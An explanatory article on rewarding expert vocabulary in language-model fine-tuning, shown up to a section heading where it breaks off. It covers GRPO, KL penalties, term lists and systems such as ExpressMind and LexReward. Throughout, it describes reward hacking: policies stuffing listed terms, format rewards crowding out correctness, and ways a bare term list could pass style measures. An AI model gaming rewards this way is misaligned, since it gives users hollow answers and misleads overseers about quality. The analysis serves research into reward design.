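# Rewarding expert vocabulary when fine-tuning language models, and how such rewards are gamed

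## How a reward for vocabulary enters training

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it general knowledge and habits of phrasing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data for a particular use, such as answering legal questions or drafting responses to traffic accidents. Developers can add a vocabulary reward during fine-tuning to make the model write as an expert would. They compile a term list of professional words and phrases, and a program gives the model's answers points for the listed terms they contain. Because the program only matches words, it awards the same points whether a term is used correctly or without purpose, and most of the disagreement about vocabulary rewards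 stems from this limitation.

### Training by reward

Fine-tuning can work by imitation or by reward. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and raise the probability of every token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and their scores determine how it is updated. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Verma (2026) describes the basic loop in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook. The policy writes several complete answers to one prompt, a reward function turns each answer into a number, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the next prompts.

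Many current projects run this loop with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer with reward r receives an advantage A:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.141. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the weakest answer has an advantage of −1.41, the middle two have 0, and the best has 1.41. The update raises the probability of the best answer and lowers that of the weakest, while the middle two contribute nothing. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one unusual answer can shift the policy.

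Dividing by the standard deviation means that only the relative spacing of the rewards counts. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce exactly the same four advantages as rewards spread more widely in the same proportions. This matters for vocabulary because a tiny difference in reward can affect training as much as a large one if nothing else separates the answers. If all four rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group.

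Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the words that earned the reward from the rest. A listed term becomes more likely because, over thousands of groups, answers that contain it repeatedly score above their group's average. Any habit that tends to accompany the term, such as longer sentences or a stiffer tone, is reinforced in the same way.

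### Two measures of drift

Training on a reward can move a policy far from normal writing. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the end point is a model that outputs nonsense. The usual safeguard is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The textbook subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it in the training objective as a separate term.

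Suppose the reference model would write "hypertension" with probability 0.1 and "high blood pressure" with probability 0.9, and the policy now gives each phrase a probability of 0.5. The divergence at that point in the sentence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If the policy's probability for "hypertension" rises to 0.9, the divergence rises to about 1.76. Developers choose a coefficient and multiply the divergence by it to get the penalty. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty at even odds is about 0.02. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0005. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift more than it limited how far the policy could drift in total. Because the penalty depends only on probabilities, it is the same for a change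 that improves the wording as for an equally large change that worsens it.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is e raised to the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of one half and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. A string of unrelated technical nouns usually has high perplexity because one noun gives little help in predicting the next. A developer may therefore set a perplexity limit alongside a vocabulary reward.

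### A weighted sum, and three ways to score terms

Points for vocabulary are rarely the whole reward. Developers typically score several qualities separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The reward in *ExpressMind* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model for expressway operators, has three such parts, one of them for vocabulary. With invented weights of 0.7 for correctness, 0.1 for format and 0.2 for vocabulary, a correct and well-formatted answer with a vocabulary score of 0.25 earns 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85. A wrong answer full of listed terms earns at most 0.3, so it can't outscore a correct one. But when all the answers being compared are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only by vocabulary, and GRPO scales up that small difference until it counts as much as a large one would.

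Developers use weighted sums more from convention than because they have judged them the best option. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that a single weighted average may miss how the parts of the reward depend on each other, and so push the policy toward a crude approximation of what the developer wants. For example, an expert term in a wrong diagnosis has no value, or even negative value, but a weighted sum still gives it full credit.

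The vocabulary part itself can follow quite different arithmetic. Consider this sentence of twelve words:

*The patient has hypertension and tachycardia, and untreated hypertension damages the kidneys.*

Suppose the term list is hypertension, tachycardia, proteinuria and nephropathy, and the developer expects all four in a good answer. A plain count gives three matches, with "hypertension" counted twice. Term density, the number of matches divided by the number of words in the text, is 3/12, or 0.25. Term coverage, the share of expected terms that appear at least once, is 2/4, or 0.5.

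Small edits affect these scores differently. If the sentence mentions hypertension a third time, the count rises to 4 and the density to 4/13, about 0.31, while coverage stays at 0.5. If a writer instead adds twelve words of plain explanation, the density halves, while the count and coverage stay the same. So a count favors repetition and length, and density favors packing terms tightly and penalizes explaining them. Coverage rewards each expected term only once, but someone has to choose the expected terms.

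A well-known reward with the same form as density was used to train *DeepSeek-R1*. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the number of words in the target language divided by the total number of words. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing grew steadily worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores held roughly level and coding scores fell slightly, which the developers accepted because people found the output easier to read. A ratio of words can evidently change how a model writes. This case is easy, though, because a word's language is enough to decide whether it should count, whereas a technical term can be on the list and still be wrong.

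### Why not simply imitate experts?

Verma gives the standard argument against training only on expert texts when the goal is a model that writes like an expert. Verma's team trained a model on thousands of examples of an expert using a search engine, finding the results thin and searching again. The trained model wrote tidy queries in the right style, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worth the trouble. Similarly, a model could learn how lawyers sound without learning when "estoppel" applies.

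However, the same handbook advises developers to stay with imitation when they only need a format or a tone, because it is then faster, cheaper and more stable. Professional wording is at least partly a matter of tone. Reinforcement learning is worth using only if the hard part is judging which term belongs where, and a reward that only matches words does not measure that judgment.

Results from legal writing are similarly mixed. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scored a model's Chinese legal style on a ten-point scale. The original model scored 3.08. Training it to imitate reference texts raised the score to 7.32. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO and a reward model (a model trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a score) raised it to 8.54. Imitation therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the total gain.

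Imitation can also damage a model, which is a more practical reason to look for an alternative. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TAT-R1*, trained one translation model by imitation and another by reward on the same Chinese–English sentence pairs, then tested both on English–German texts heavy with terminology. The imitation-trained model mostly wrote Chinese instead of German and got 0.08 percent of the terms right. The reward-trained model got 56.42 percent right, but the model had already scored 53.29 percent before any of this training. Most of the gap therefore comes from the damage done by imitation, which reinforcement learning avoided.

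Cost is another reason to reward vocabulary. Training by imitation requires a good expert answer for every prompt, and specialist fields are often short of those, whereas a term list works on any prompt. Reinforcement learning also requires a score for every answer the policy samples. The first model in the *DeepSeek-R1* project trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Matching words in that many answers with a program costs almost nothing, while grading them all with a judge model (a language model that grades answers) costs much more.

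Most developers train a model by imitation first and with a reward afterwards, and GRPO more or less requires that order. If the model never writes a given term, none of its answers earn points for it, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Verma had the same problem with search queries. At first every query was malformed and every answer scored the same, and learning began only after a short round of imitation on a few hundred examples.

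### When the score is not the goal

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. Exam marks are a proxy for knowledge, and listed terms are a proxy for expertise. Proxies are hard to avoid, because nobody can write "be useful to a cardiologist" as a formula, but they can mislead from the start. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and had GPT-4 grade the results from 1 to 5. Training on this reward lowered the score of a three-billion-parameter model from 3.59 to 3.37, and that of a model half its size from 3.21 to 2.62. When the reward came from a small model trained on human quality ratings, the same two models rose to 3.98 and 3.74. GPT-4 is known to give long answers higher grades, so the exact figures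 deserve some caution.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It requires no planning, because the policy produces many variations, some of them score well for the wrong reason, and the update makes those more likely. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), on a medical search agent, reports a case closer to a vocabulary reward. The developers added a small reward for correct format to the reward for correct answers. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without improving. The format reward was easier to earn, and it dominated despite its small weight.

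Vocabulary rewards encourage term stuffing, or keyword stuffing, a form of reward hacking in which the model adds listed terms that contribute nothing to the answer. With the medical list above, the text "Hypertension, tachycardia, proteinuria, nephropathy" on its own scores the maximum of 1 on both term density and term coverage but gives the patient no useful information. A real policy is unlikely to go that far while other parts of the reward and a KL penalty constrain it. It is more likely to add an unnecessary "hypertension" to an otherwise sound paragraph, which is much harder to spot.

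### What to pay for

Developers and researchers have taken four positions on what to reward. The first is to reward any term on an expert list, wherever the policy uses it. The second is to reward a professional pattern of term use, as Cai and colleagues do when they compare the mix of legal terms in an answer with the mix in real court judgments. The third is to reward only the terms a task calls for, such as the correct German word for a technical noun in the English source. The fourth is to reward only substance, so that technical terms earn nothing unless they make the answer more correct or more useful.

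## The case for paying for terms on an expert list

The simplest of the four positions is to reward every listed term the policy writes. Developers can justify this if good answers tend to contain the terms, even if using a term doesn't prove expertise. A word match is then a rough sign of quality that is easy to compute and needs no reference answer.

A matching program also gives the same answer the same score every time, and anyone can trace where the points came from. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *DobicVLM* for a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They object that reward models are opaque and often unstable, and they consider auditable rules a requirement for clinical use. A radiologist who has never trained a model can read a list of anatomical terms and add a missing one in a minute. Fixing the same gap in a reward model would probably mean collecting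 new comparisons and retraining it.

Partial credit matters under GRPO when all the answers to a hard prompt are wrong, because a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score. A term score still ranks an accident plan that mentions the leaking chemical above one that doesn't. But the policy learns from such a group to mention more hazards, which may or may not bring it closer to a correct plan.

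Some jobs require exact terms. Police, tow-truck crews and control-room staff, for example, may all have to act on the same accident plan. "Upstream interception" refers to one procedure, stopping traffic before it reaches the accident, while "hold the cars back" could mean several. Rewarding the standard term is therefore closer to rewarding correctness in such a plan than in an essay.

### Where ExpressMind's list came from

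ExpressMind writes accident plans of this kind. Each plan has four labeled stages, which describe the incident, infer its causes, set out a response and evaluate that response. Wang and colleagues built the model on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They had already trained it on traffic law, policy documents and a large set of questions and answers, but its plans for unfamiliar accidents often lacked a complete line of reasoning from the scene to the strategy. They added reinforcement learning mainly to fix this, so vocabulary is one part of a reward meant mainly to encourage orderly reasoning.

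Wang and colleagues built the term list from more than 500 emergency plans and national standards. They extracted keywords with TF-IDF and filtered the results by hand so that each term suited a particular stage. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ranks words by how well they distinguish one document from the rest of a collection. Its common form multiplies the term's share of all the words in the document (term frequency) by the natural logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents containing the term (inverse document frequency).

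Suppose a 1,000-word plan belongs to a collection of 500. It uses "emergency" 30 times, but 490 of the plans contain that word, so the word scores 0.03 × ln(500/490), or about 0.0006. It uses "gating control" (limiting how many vehicles may enter a stretch of road) only 4 times, but just 20 plans contain that term, so the term scores 0.004 × ln(500/20), or about 0.013, roughly twenty times as much.

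With this method, a word that occurs in only one document gets the largest boost, so the name of a local bridge can rank above a technical term. A term that occurs in every document scores zero, even if it is standard in the profession. Filtering by hand removes the bridge's name, but it can't restore a standard term that never made the shortlist. Comparing the plans with ordinary text as well would make such omissions less likely, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

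The terms are divided into four lists, one for each stage. Translated from Chinese, the terms for describing the incident include "multi-vehicle pileup", "hazardous chemical leakage" and "visibility range". The terms for causes include "brake failure" and "fatigue driving", those for the response include "remote diversion" and "green wave control", and those for the evaluation include "residual congestion" and "public sentiment monitoring". A term earns points only in its own stage, so naming causes in the response section adds nothing to the score. But the same four lists apply to every accident, so a plan for two cars that touched bumpers in the rain earns as much for "hazardous chemical leakage" as a plan for a burning tanker.

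Developers can also use a ready-made list instead of mining documents for terms. *RephQA* (2025), on public-health answers, takes its terms from a Harvard medical dictionary, though it uses them to penalize jargon rather than reward it. A dictionary is quicker to obtain, but it doesn't show which terms practitioners use in a particular kind of document. Wang and colleagues got that information from their 500 plans.

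### The reward, piece by piece

ExpressMind's total reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

R = λ₁ × structure + λ₂ × knowledge + λ₃ × similarity

The structure part gives one point for each of the four stage labels if they appear in the right order. Because of how the formula handles missing labels, a plan missing only the last label gets 3 points, but a plan missing any other label gets none.

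The similarity part compares the plan with past expert work. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program feeds this model the causes and the response, measures how closely the result matches each of five similar past cases, and keeps the best match. So the reward as a whole needs reference material, even though the vocabulary part doesn't.

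Vocabulary enters through the knowledge part:

knowledge = average over the four stages of (ω × listed terms in the stage / length of the stage) − η × max(0, perplexity − threshold)

The first half is term density, which the program calculates separately for each stage. The weight ω lets the developers make terms count for more in one stage than in another. If a plan has four stages of 50 words each, containing 5, 3, 4 and 2 listed terms, the densities are 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04. With all four weights set to 1, the average is 0.07.

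The second half is a penalty for text that doesn't read like normal writing. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model computes the perplexity of the whole plan. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that only the most surprising 5 percent of validation texts, which are held back from training, exceed it. The penalty is zero up to the threshold and then grows in proportion to the excess. With an invented threshold of 20 and η at 0.01, a plan with a perplexity of 27 would lose 0.07, which cancels the whole vocabulary score in the example above. The developers say the penalty is meant to prevent "incoherent keyword lists". A high enough η should do that, though a fluent plan with a few superfluous terms could still pass.

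Wang and colleagues describe this part of the reward as maximizing the coverage of expert terminology, but the formula divides by the length of the stage, so it measures density. The policy can therefore double its score for a 50-word stage by cutting it to 25 words and keeping all the listed terms. Someone standing on a hard shoulder may well prefer the shorter version, but the 25 missing words, none of which are on the list, may explain how far back to put the cones.

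It is also unclear whether repeated terms count. The formula uses the symbol for the overlap of two sets, and a set contains each item only once, so read literally, a repeated term adds nothing. But programmers often implement such a formula by counting every match, and Wang and colleagues don't say which they did. If a 50-word stage uses "remote diversion" three times and two other listed terms once each, it scores 3/50, or 0.06, when only distinct terms count and 5/50, or 0.10, when all matches count. If the policy then writes "remote diversion" twice more, adding four words, counting distinct terms slightly penalizes the repetition by lowering the score to 3/54, about 0.056, while counting all matches rewards it by raising the score to 7/54, about 0.13.

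The paper gives no values for λ, ω or η, so it is impossible to work out how strongly vocabulary influenced training. Before weighting, the structure score goes up to 4 and similarity up to 1, while the density in the example was 0.07. If the three weights were equal, a single missing label would outweigh almost any number of terms. But once the model had learned the format and every plan in a group had its labels in order, only similarity and vocabulary would make their rewards differ.

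The policy wrote 16 plans for each prompt, and the KL coefficient was 0.04, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*. Wang and colleagues expect the KL penalty to also keep the model's wording close to the standardized traffic terminology it learned during fine-tuning. This conflicts slightly with the vocabulary reward. If the fine-tuned model already uses the terms about as often as an expert would, the KL penalty favors keeping that rate, while the density score keeps rising with every extra term.

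### What ExpressMind's tests measured

A judge model scored the finished plans on five criteria. After reinforcement learning, ExpressMind scored between 8.0 and 9.0 on safety compliance and actionability, well above general-purpose models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-32B. The version without reinforcement learning scored lowest of all the models compared. Something in the reward evidently raised the judge's scores substantially.

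However, several of the criteria overlap with the reward itself:

- "Cause depth" covers the accuracy of the causal analysis, but also the correct use of professional terminology.
- "Preventive insight", despite its name, checks whether the plan completes the four stages, and the structure part pays for exactly that.
- "Actionability" favors concise plans with a high density of information, and a density reward pushes in the same direction.

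This is legitimate, since the developers wanted plans with those features. But a model could gain on all three criteria by learning the labels, the terms and a terse style, without making better decisions about the accident. The safety criterion is more convincing. It covers safety distances, protection at the scene and instructions for evacuating people, which neither the labels nor most of the example terms would supply. The similarity part might supply them, because it makes plans more like past expert cases. If so, the safety gain would support using reference cases, not the term list.

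An ablation, in which developers repeat the training with one part removed, could settle the matter. Wang and colleagues compared the model with and without the whole reinforcement learning stage, so all three parts of the reward changed at once, and they report no run with λ₂ set to zero. Such a run could have come out either way. Before reinforcement learning, ExpressMind scored lower than the general-purpose models, which suggests that it had some basic defect, possibly in how it laid out a plan. Rewarding structure alone may have repaired most of that defect.

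Wang and colleagues report a 16.7 percent rise in the occurrence of professional vocabulary, but they attribute it to retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant material while it answers, so the figure is not direct evidence for the vocabulary reward. ExpressMind first writes a draft. A language model picks out keywords, including everyday phrases such as "long queue" and "red-green light", and the system searches for them in a knowledge base organized around standardized traffic terms. The language model then rewrites the draft with the standard terms. They tested retrieval on 300 questions about regulations and technical specifications, not on accident plans.

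The retrieval result somewhat weakens the case for the vocabulary reward. If a lookup can swap in the right terms after the model has drafted its answer, developers can get professional wording without rewarding it in training, and they can update the terms without retraining. The reward still has advantages, since the lookup takes time on every answer and can only change the wording of a draft. But to justify the reward, Wang and colleagues would need to show that it improves a system that already has the lookup.

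### Other systems that pay for listed terms

DobicVLM rewards term coverage, whereas ExpressMind rewards term density. Adewuyi and colleagues drew up a fixed set of anatomical terms, such as "cardiac silhouette" and "lung fields", and a program calculates the share of them that appears in the report. This share has a weight of 0.30 in the total reward. The other weights are 0.30 for having the right section headings, 0.35 for word overlap with a radiologist's conclusions, and 0.05 for staying within length limits. If the set had ten terms, the first use of each would add 0.03 to the total.

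A checklist of expert terms is better suited to X-ray reports than to most writing, because radiologists routinely comment on the structures in an image, including the normal ones. "The costophrenic angles are clear" is useful to the doctor reading the report because fluid collects in these corners, where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Naming the structure is therefore part of the task, but a model earns the same reward for writing "clear" as for writing "blunted", regardless of which is true.

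Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, rated reports on 69 new cases without knowing which model had written them. They compared DobicVLM with MedGemma-4B, the Google medical model it started from:

| Criterion | MedGemma-4B | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of the conclusions | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Completeness | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Few invented findings | 68.8% | 65.1% |
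| Appropriate referral | 48.3% | 30.9% |

Terminology improved a little, but DobicVLM did slightly worse on completeness. This is surprising because the physicians were judging whether a report covered the relevant anatomy, which the checklist was meant to encourage. Adewuyi and colleagues explain the lower completeness as a deliberate preference for accurate reports over exhaustive ones, but that is hard to reconcile with a reward that puts 30 percent of its weight on naming as many structures as possible. With 69 cases, both the gain in terminology and the loss in completeness may just be noise, since the differences are only two or three points.

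The fall in referrals is too large to dismiss so easily. Adewuyi and colleagues think it happened because the overlap part of the reward scored only the conclusions, while recommendations for follow-up were in a different section. If they are right, the model made fewer useful recommendations because no part of the reward covered them. As with ExpressMind, there was no training run without the checklist. The comparison with MedGemma-4B also mixes the effects of two kinds of training, because that model had neither imitation training on local reports nor reinforcement learning.

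Adewuyi also led work on a model for maternal and child health. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) combines rule-based rewards for the diagnosis, the clinical findings, the urgency of the case and its management. These rewards depend on whether selected clinical features appear in the text. Repeating a feature that has already matched can leave the score unchanged, whereas ExpressMind's formula leaves the effect of repetition unclear. The rewards don't penalize length or repetition, however. For findings and management, the program can also count text in the model's reasoning before the answer, so a finding can earn points even if the doctor never reads it.

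The test for this model used 217 pairs of related cases in which a few details call for different diagnoses, and the model had to get both cases right. When it answered directly, it succeeded on 52.1 percent of pairs after imitation and 53.5 percent after reinforcement learning. When it reasoned first and had a second chance to finish its answer, the figures were 60.8 and 63.6 percent. The gains from reinforcement learning are small and reflect the combined effect of four rewards, including the one for diagnosis.

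In MamaReason, the model failed to give a usable answer on its first attempt in 93 of 434 cases before reinforcement learning and 94 after, so a reward with no length penalty did not make it ramble more often. Among the failed attempts that contained a clear diagnosis, 26 of 75 stated it repeatedly before reinforcement learning and 35 of 75 did after. Adewuyi and colleagues stress that the model already repeated itself before the reward was introduced. The habit may still have grown, but a difference of nine cases is weak evidence for that.

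For a reward that counts terms with no regard for content, there is an example from law. *Better Call Reward* (2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, on a proxy for "surface lawyerliness" that ignores whether the answer is correct, or even whether it is a complete sentence. This is a deliberately crude reward for studying reward hacking, not a recipe for a product. It adds up three features with different weights:

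reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the answer differs from the untrained model's average. If the untrained model used 8 jargon terms on average with a standard deviation of 3, an answer with 14 would have a z-score of 2 and get 1.4 points for jargon. The formula caps every z-score at 3, so in this example jargon would stop adding to the reward only after 17 terms, more than twice the untrained model's average.

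The four systems differ most in how they treat repetition and added explanation:

| System | What earns points | Repeating a listed term | Adding plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, expressways | Density of listed terms in each stage | Unclear | Lowers the score |
| Adewuyi and colleagues, chest X-rays | Share of anatomical terms present | No effect | No effect within the length limits |
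| Adewuyi and colleagues, maternal health | Presence of selected clinical features | Can have no effect | No length penalty |
| *Better Call Reward*, law | Number of jargon terms, up to a limit | Depends on how the program counts | Raises the score slightly, up to a limit |

A developer who wants a list-based reward would do best to start from the chest X-ray version. Rewarding coverage creates no incentive to repeat a term or strip out explanation, and a professional can still read and correct the whole list. But the reward works only as well as the list fits the prompt. Nearly every chest X-ray shows the same anatomy, so one checklist can serve them all, but accidents vary much more. In specialist translation, the required terms change with every text. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes a GRPO reward for this task that takes the terms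 from each prompt and scores the output by the share of them it contains.

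## The case for matching how professionals use their terms

A reward for listed terms never falls when an answer adds more terms or a greater variety of them. Professionals, however, use a term only where it fits. A judge writes "joint liability" when several parties share liability, leaves it out of other cases, and uses ordinary words for much of the rest. On this view, the reward should fall as an answer's mix of technical and ordinary words moves away from that of real professional documents, whether it has too few terms or too many.

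Models err in both directions. *CLASE* (Ma, Ye and Xie, 2026), which presents a method for scoring Chinese legal style, describes some model-written legal text as too colloquial or nonstandard in its terms. It describes other text as overcompensating with wordy, needlessly complex or archaic phrasing, often to the point of inventing legal concepts. Rewarding the use of listed terms can help with colloquial wording, but it may well make the overcompensation worse.

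A model can also overshoot during training. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue novels and rewarded it with a judge model's scores. Its average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, while the human authors averaged 17.1. In another run, they multiplied the judge's score by a score for closeness to the human passage on 12 features, such as sentence length and semicolon use. Sentences then averaged 19.7 words, and the quality score was 8.2 in both runs, on a scale where the human text scores 10. So a target can limit a tendency that a one-way reward encourages. But none of the 12 features counts technical terms, and the features closest to vocabulary, such as the share of long words, hardly changed.

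### Five measures of legal style

The fullest attempt to apply this idea to professional vocabulary is LexReward, which Cai and colleagues released in September 2026. With help from legal experts, they divided the quality of a Chinese legal answer into three dimensions. Element covers the content, meaning the parties, facts, statutes and decisions. Chain covers the reasoning, which should be complete, correct, in a logical order and free of repetition. Style covers the wording. Element requires a judge model to score, as does Chain in some tasks, but a program can compute Style from the answer alone.

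The program compares the answer with 1,000 authentic court judgments on five measures:

| Measure | What the program compares | Average deviation of authentic judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Word specificity | Mix of legal terms | 12.307 |
| Subjective word control | Mix of sentiment words | 12.696 |
| Sentence cohesion | Conjunctions as a share of all words | 0.012 |
| Sentence structure | Mean and standard deviation of sentence length | 26.057 |
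| Collocation correctness | Share of three- to six-word phrases that are common in judgments | 0.282 |

The raw deviations are on very different scales, so the program divides each one by its average across 986 authentic documents, shown in the right-hand column. It then averages the five results and negates the average. The best possible score is 0, and authentic judgments average −1 by construction.

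### The formula for legal terms

Word specificity is the measure that deals with technical vocabulary. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the program scans the text from the start and takes the longest match it can find in a legal lexicon. It then works out each term's share of all the legal terms in the answer, and compares these shares with those in the judgments:

divergence = sum over all terms of P × ln(P / Q)

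P is the term's share in the judgments and Q is its share in the answer. The formula is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers use to measure a policy's drift, applied to word counts. It cannot be computed if Q is zero, so the program gives every absent term a value of 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose the lexicon has only two terms, "custody" and "breach of contract", and each accounts for half of the uses in the judgments. An answer that uses both equally often has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5), which is 0. If the answer uses only "breach of contract", that term's share is almost 1 and the share of "custody" is 10⁻¹⁰, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/10⁻¹⁰), or about 10.8.

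Adding more terms in the same proportions does not raise the reward. An answer that uses each term 20 times has the same shares, and so the same divergence, as one that uses each term twice. This removes the incentive to pack in terms, which a density reward like ExpressMind's creates.

However, the divergence depends much more on whether a term appears at all than on how often. If the answer uses "breach of contract" 99 times and "custody" once, the divergence is only 1.6, so a single mention removes most of the 10.8 penalty for omitting "custody". In practice, the measure behaves rather like term coverage, with extra weight on the terms that judges use most, and it still rewards a policy for inserting a common term that it had left out.

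The formula also doesn't depend on the question. A good answer about a late-delivery dispute has no reason to mention custody, yet it gets the penalty of 10.8, and an irrelevant remark about custody would improve its score. This is a known weakness of comparing word counts. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) rejects such distances as a reward for long texts because differences in topic are easily mistaken for differences in style.

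The average of 12.3 for authentic judgments shows how large the effect is. An absent term adds at most about 23 times its share in the judgments, so a typical judgment must lack terms that make up roughly half of all the uses in the corpus. This is expected because a single case needs only a fraction of the legal vocabulary. But it means the formula gives its best score to a blend of every kind of case, which no competent judge would write.

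### What would catch a bare list

A list of legal terms in the right proportions, with no sentences around them, has a word-specificity divergence of 0. It scores better on this measure than the judgments the proportions came from. Whether the Style reward as a whole would reject the list depends on the other four measures.

Subjective word control would probably not catch the list. If the list contains no sentiment words, every word in the sentiment lexicon gets the same tiny value, and the program rescales these values into equal shares. The divergence then can't exceed the natural logarithm of the lexicon's size, which is 9.2 for a lexicon of 10,000 words. Authentic judgments average 12.7, so the list scores better than they do on this measure too.

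The measure of sentence cohesion would catch the list, because conjunctions make up 1.91 percent of the words in the judgments and none of the words in the list, a deviation 1.65 times the usual one. The measure of sentence structure would also catch it if each term stood on its own line. Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 characters with a standard deviation of 45.3, so lines averaging 4 characters with a standard deviation of 1 would deviate 2.9 times as much as an authentic judgment usually does. But the policy could easily fix both faults without adding any meaning, by writing "and" about once every 52 words and placing its full stops at suitable intervals.

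The remaining measure, collocation correctness, is much harder to satisfy with a list of terms. The program collects phrases of three to six words that occur in at least ten of the judgments, then calculates what share of the answer's phrases are among them. A list of terms would contain few or none. To score well, the policy has to use these phrases about as often as real judgments do, because it loses points for using too many or too few.

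One measure in five may not be enough, though. The list with "and" and full stops added would score close to 0 on three measures and at most about 0.7 on subjective words. It would rank below the average authentic judgment only if its collocation deviation were more than four times the usual one, which would require about 60 percent of the phrases in real judgments to be stock phrases. Cai and colleagues don't report the actual share, but they could settle the question by scoring a few such lists.

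### Matching a range or a group

An average is a flawed target because real documents vary. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how much two consecutive passages of human writing differ, and expressing a model's deviation as a multiple of that difference. It also treats output that is much more uniform than human writing as a failure. A reward that pulls every answer toward one mean encourages that uniformity.

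One remedy is to tolerate small differences. In the reward that Li and colleagues used for novels, a feature gets full marks if it lies within one standard deviation of its value in the human passage. Beyond that, the score falls linearly to its minimum at four standard deviations. With a minimum of 0, a feature 2.5 standard deviations away would score 0.5. Copying the exact numbers therefore earns no extra reward. The target also comes from the human continuation of the same story, which largely avoids the problem of topic but requires a human text for every training prompt.

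Another option is to match the average of many answers and let individual answers differ. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several completions of one prompt. Each completion earns points for resembling the reference text and loses points for resembling the other completions. The method measures resemblance by comparing a neural network's internal representations of the texts. If half of the suitable completions would use one term and half another, a group that splits evenly matches the average, and no single completion has to use both. In tests on programming and translation, the method did better than imitation and about as well as rewarding correct answers. Nobody seems to have tried it on professional terms.

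### Whether the measures track expert opinion

The five Style measures can partly distinguish authentic judgments from a model's versions. Cai and colleagues gave the program pairs of the two and counted how often it chose the authentic one. It did so in 76.5 percent of pairs using the two lexical measures (legal terms and sentiment words), 77.5 percent using the three syntactic measures (sentence length, conjunctions and stock phrases), and 79.0 percent using all five. So the lexical measures add little to the syntactic ones.

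They also trained a reward model on the program's rankings of answers that five language models gave to the same prompts. The reward model learned to predict which of two answers the program ranked higher. It chose the authentic judgment in 81.75 percent of pairs, more often than the program did. But a general-purpose reward model with no special legal training reached 78.5 percent, close to the score of the five handmade measures.

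The work of Ma and colleagues is more informative about recognizing good style, which isn't quite the same as telling a legal judgment from an imitation. They had one language model rewrite judgments in everyday language and another turn them back into legal language. They then used the differences between the originals and the restored versions to train a statistical model to identify which linguistic features mark authentic writing. Their final score, CLASE-Mix, gives half its weight to 25 of these features and half to a judge model that sees examples of good and bad phrasing.

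Two legal experts rated 200 restored documents that the statistical model had not been trained on. CLASE-Mix's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.79 for the features alone and 0.32 for the judge model alone. This is probably the best evidence for matching professional usage, since scores based on counting the right features tracked the experts' ratings far more closely than a language model's scores did.

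However, the documents came from a model that had not been trained to raise its score, and the correlation may not hold after such training. Ma and colleagues warn that a policy trained on the features alone might learn to produce the markers without writing any better, so they recommend keeping the judge model in the score.

### What training on style achieved

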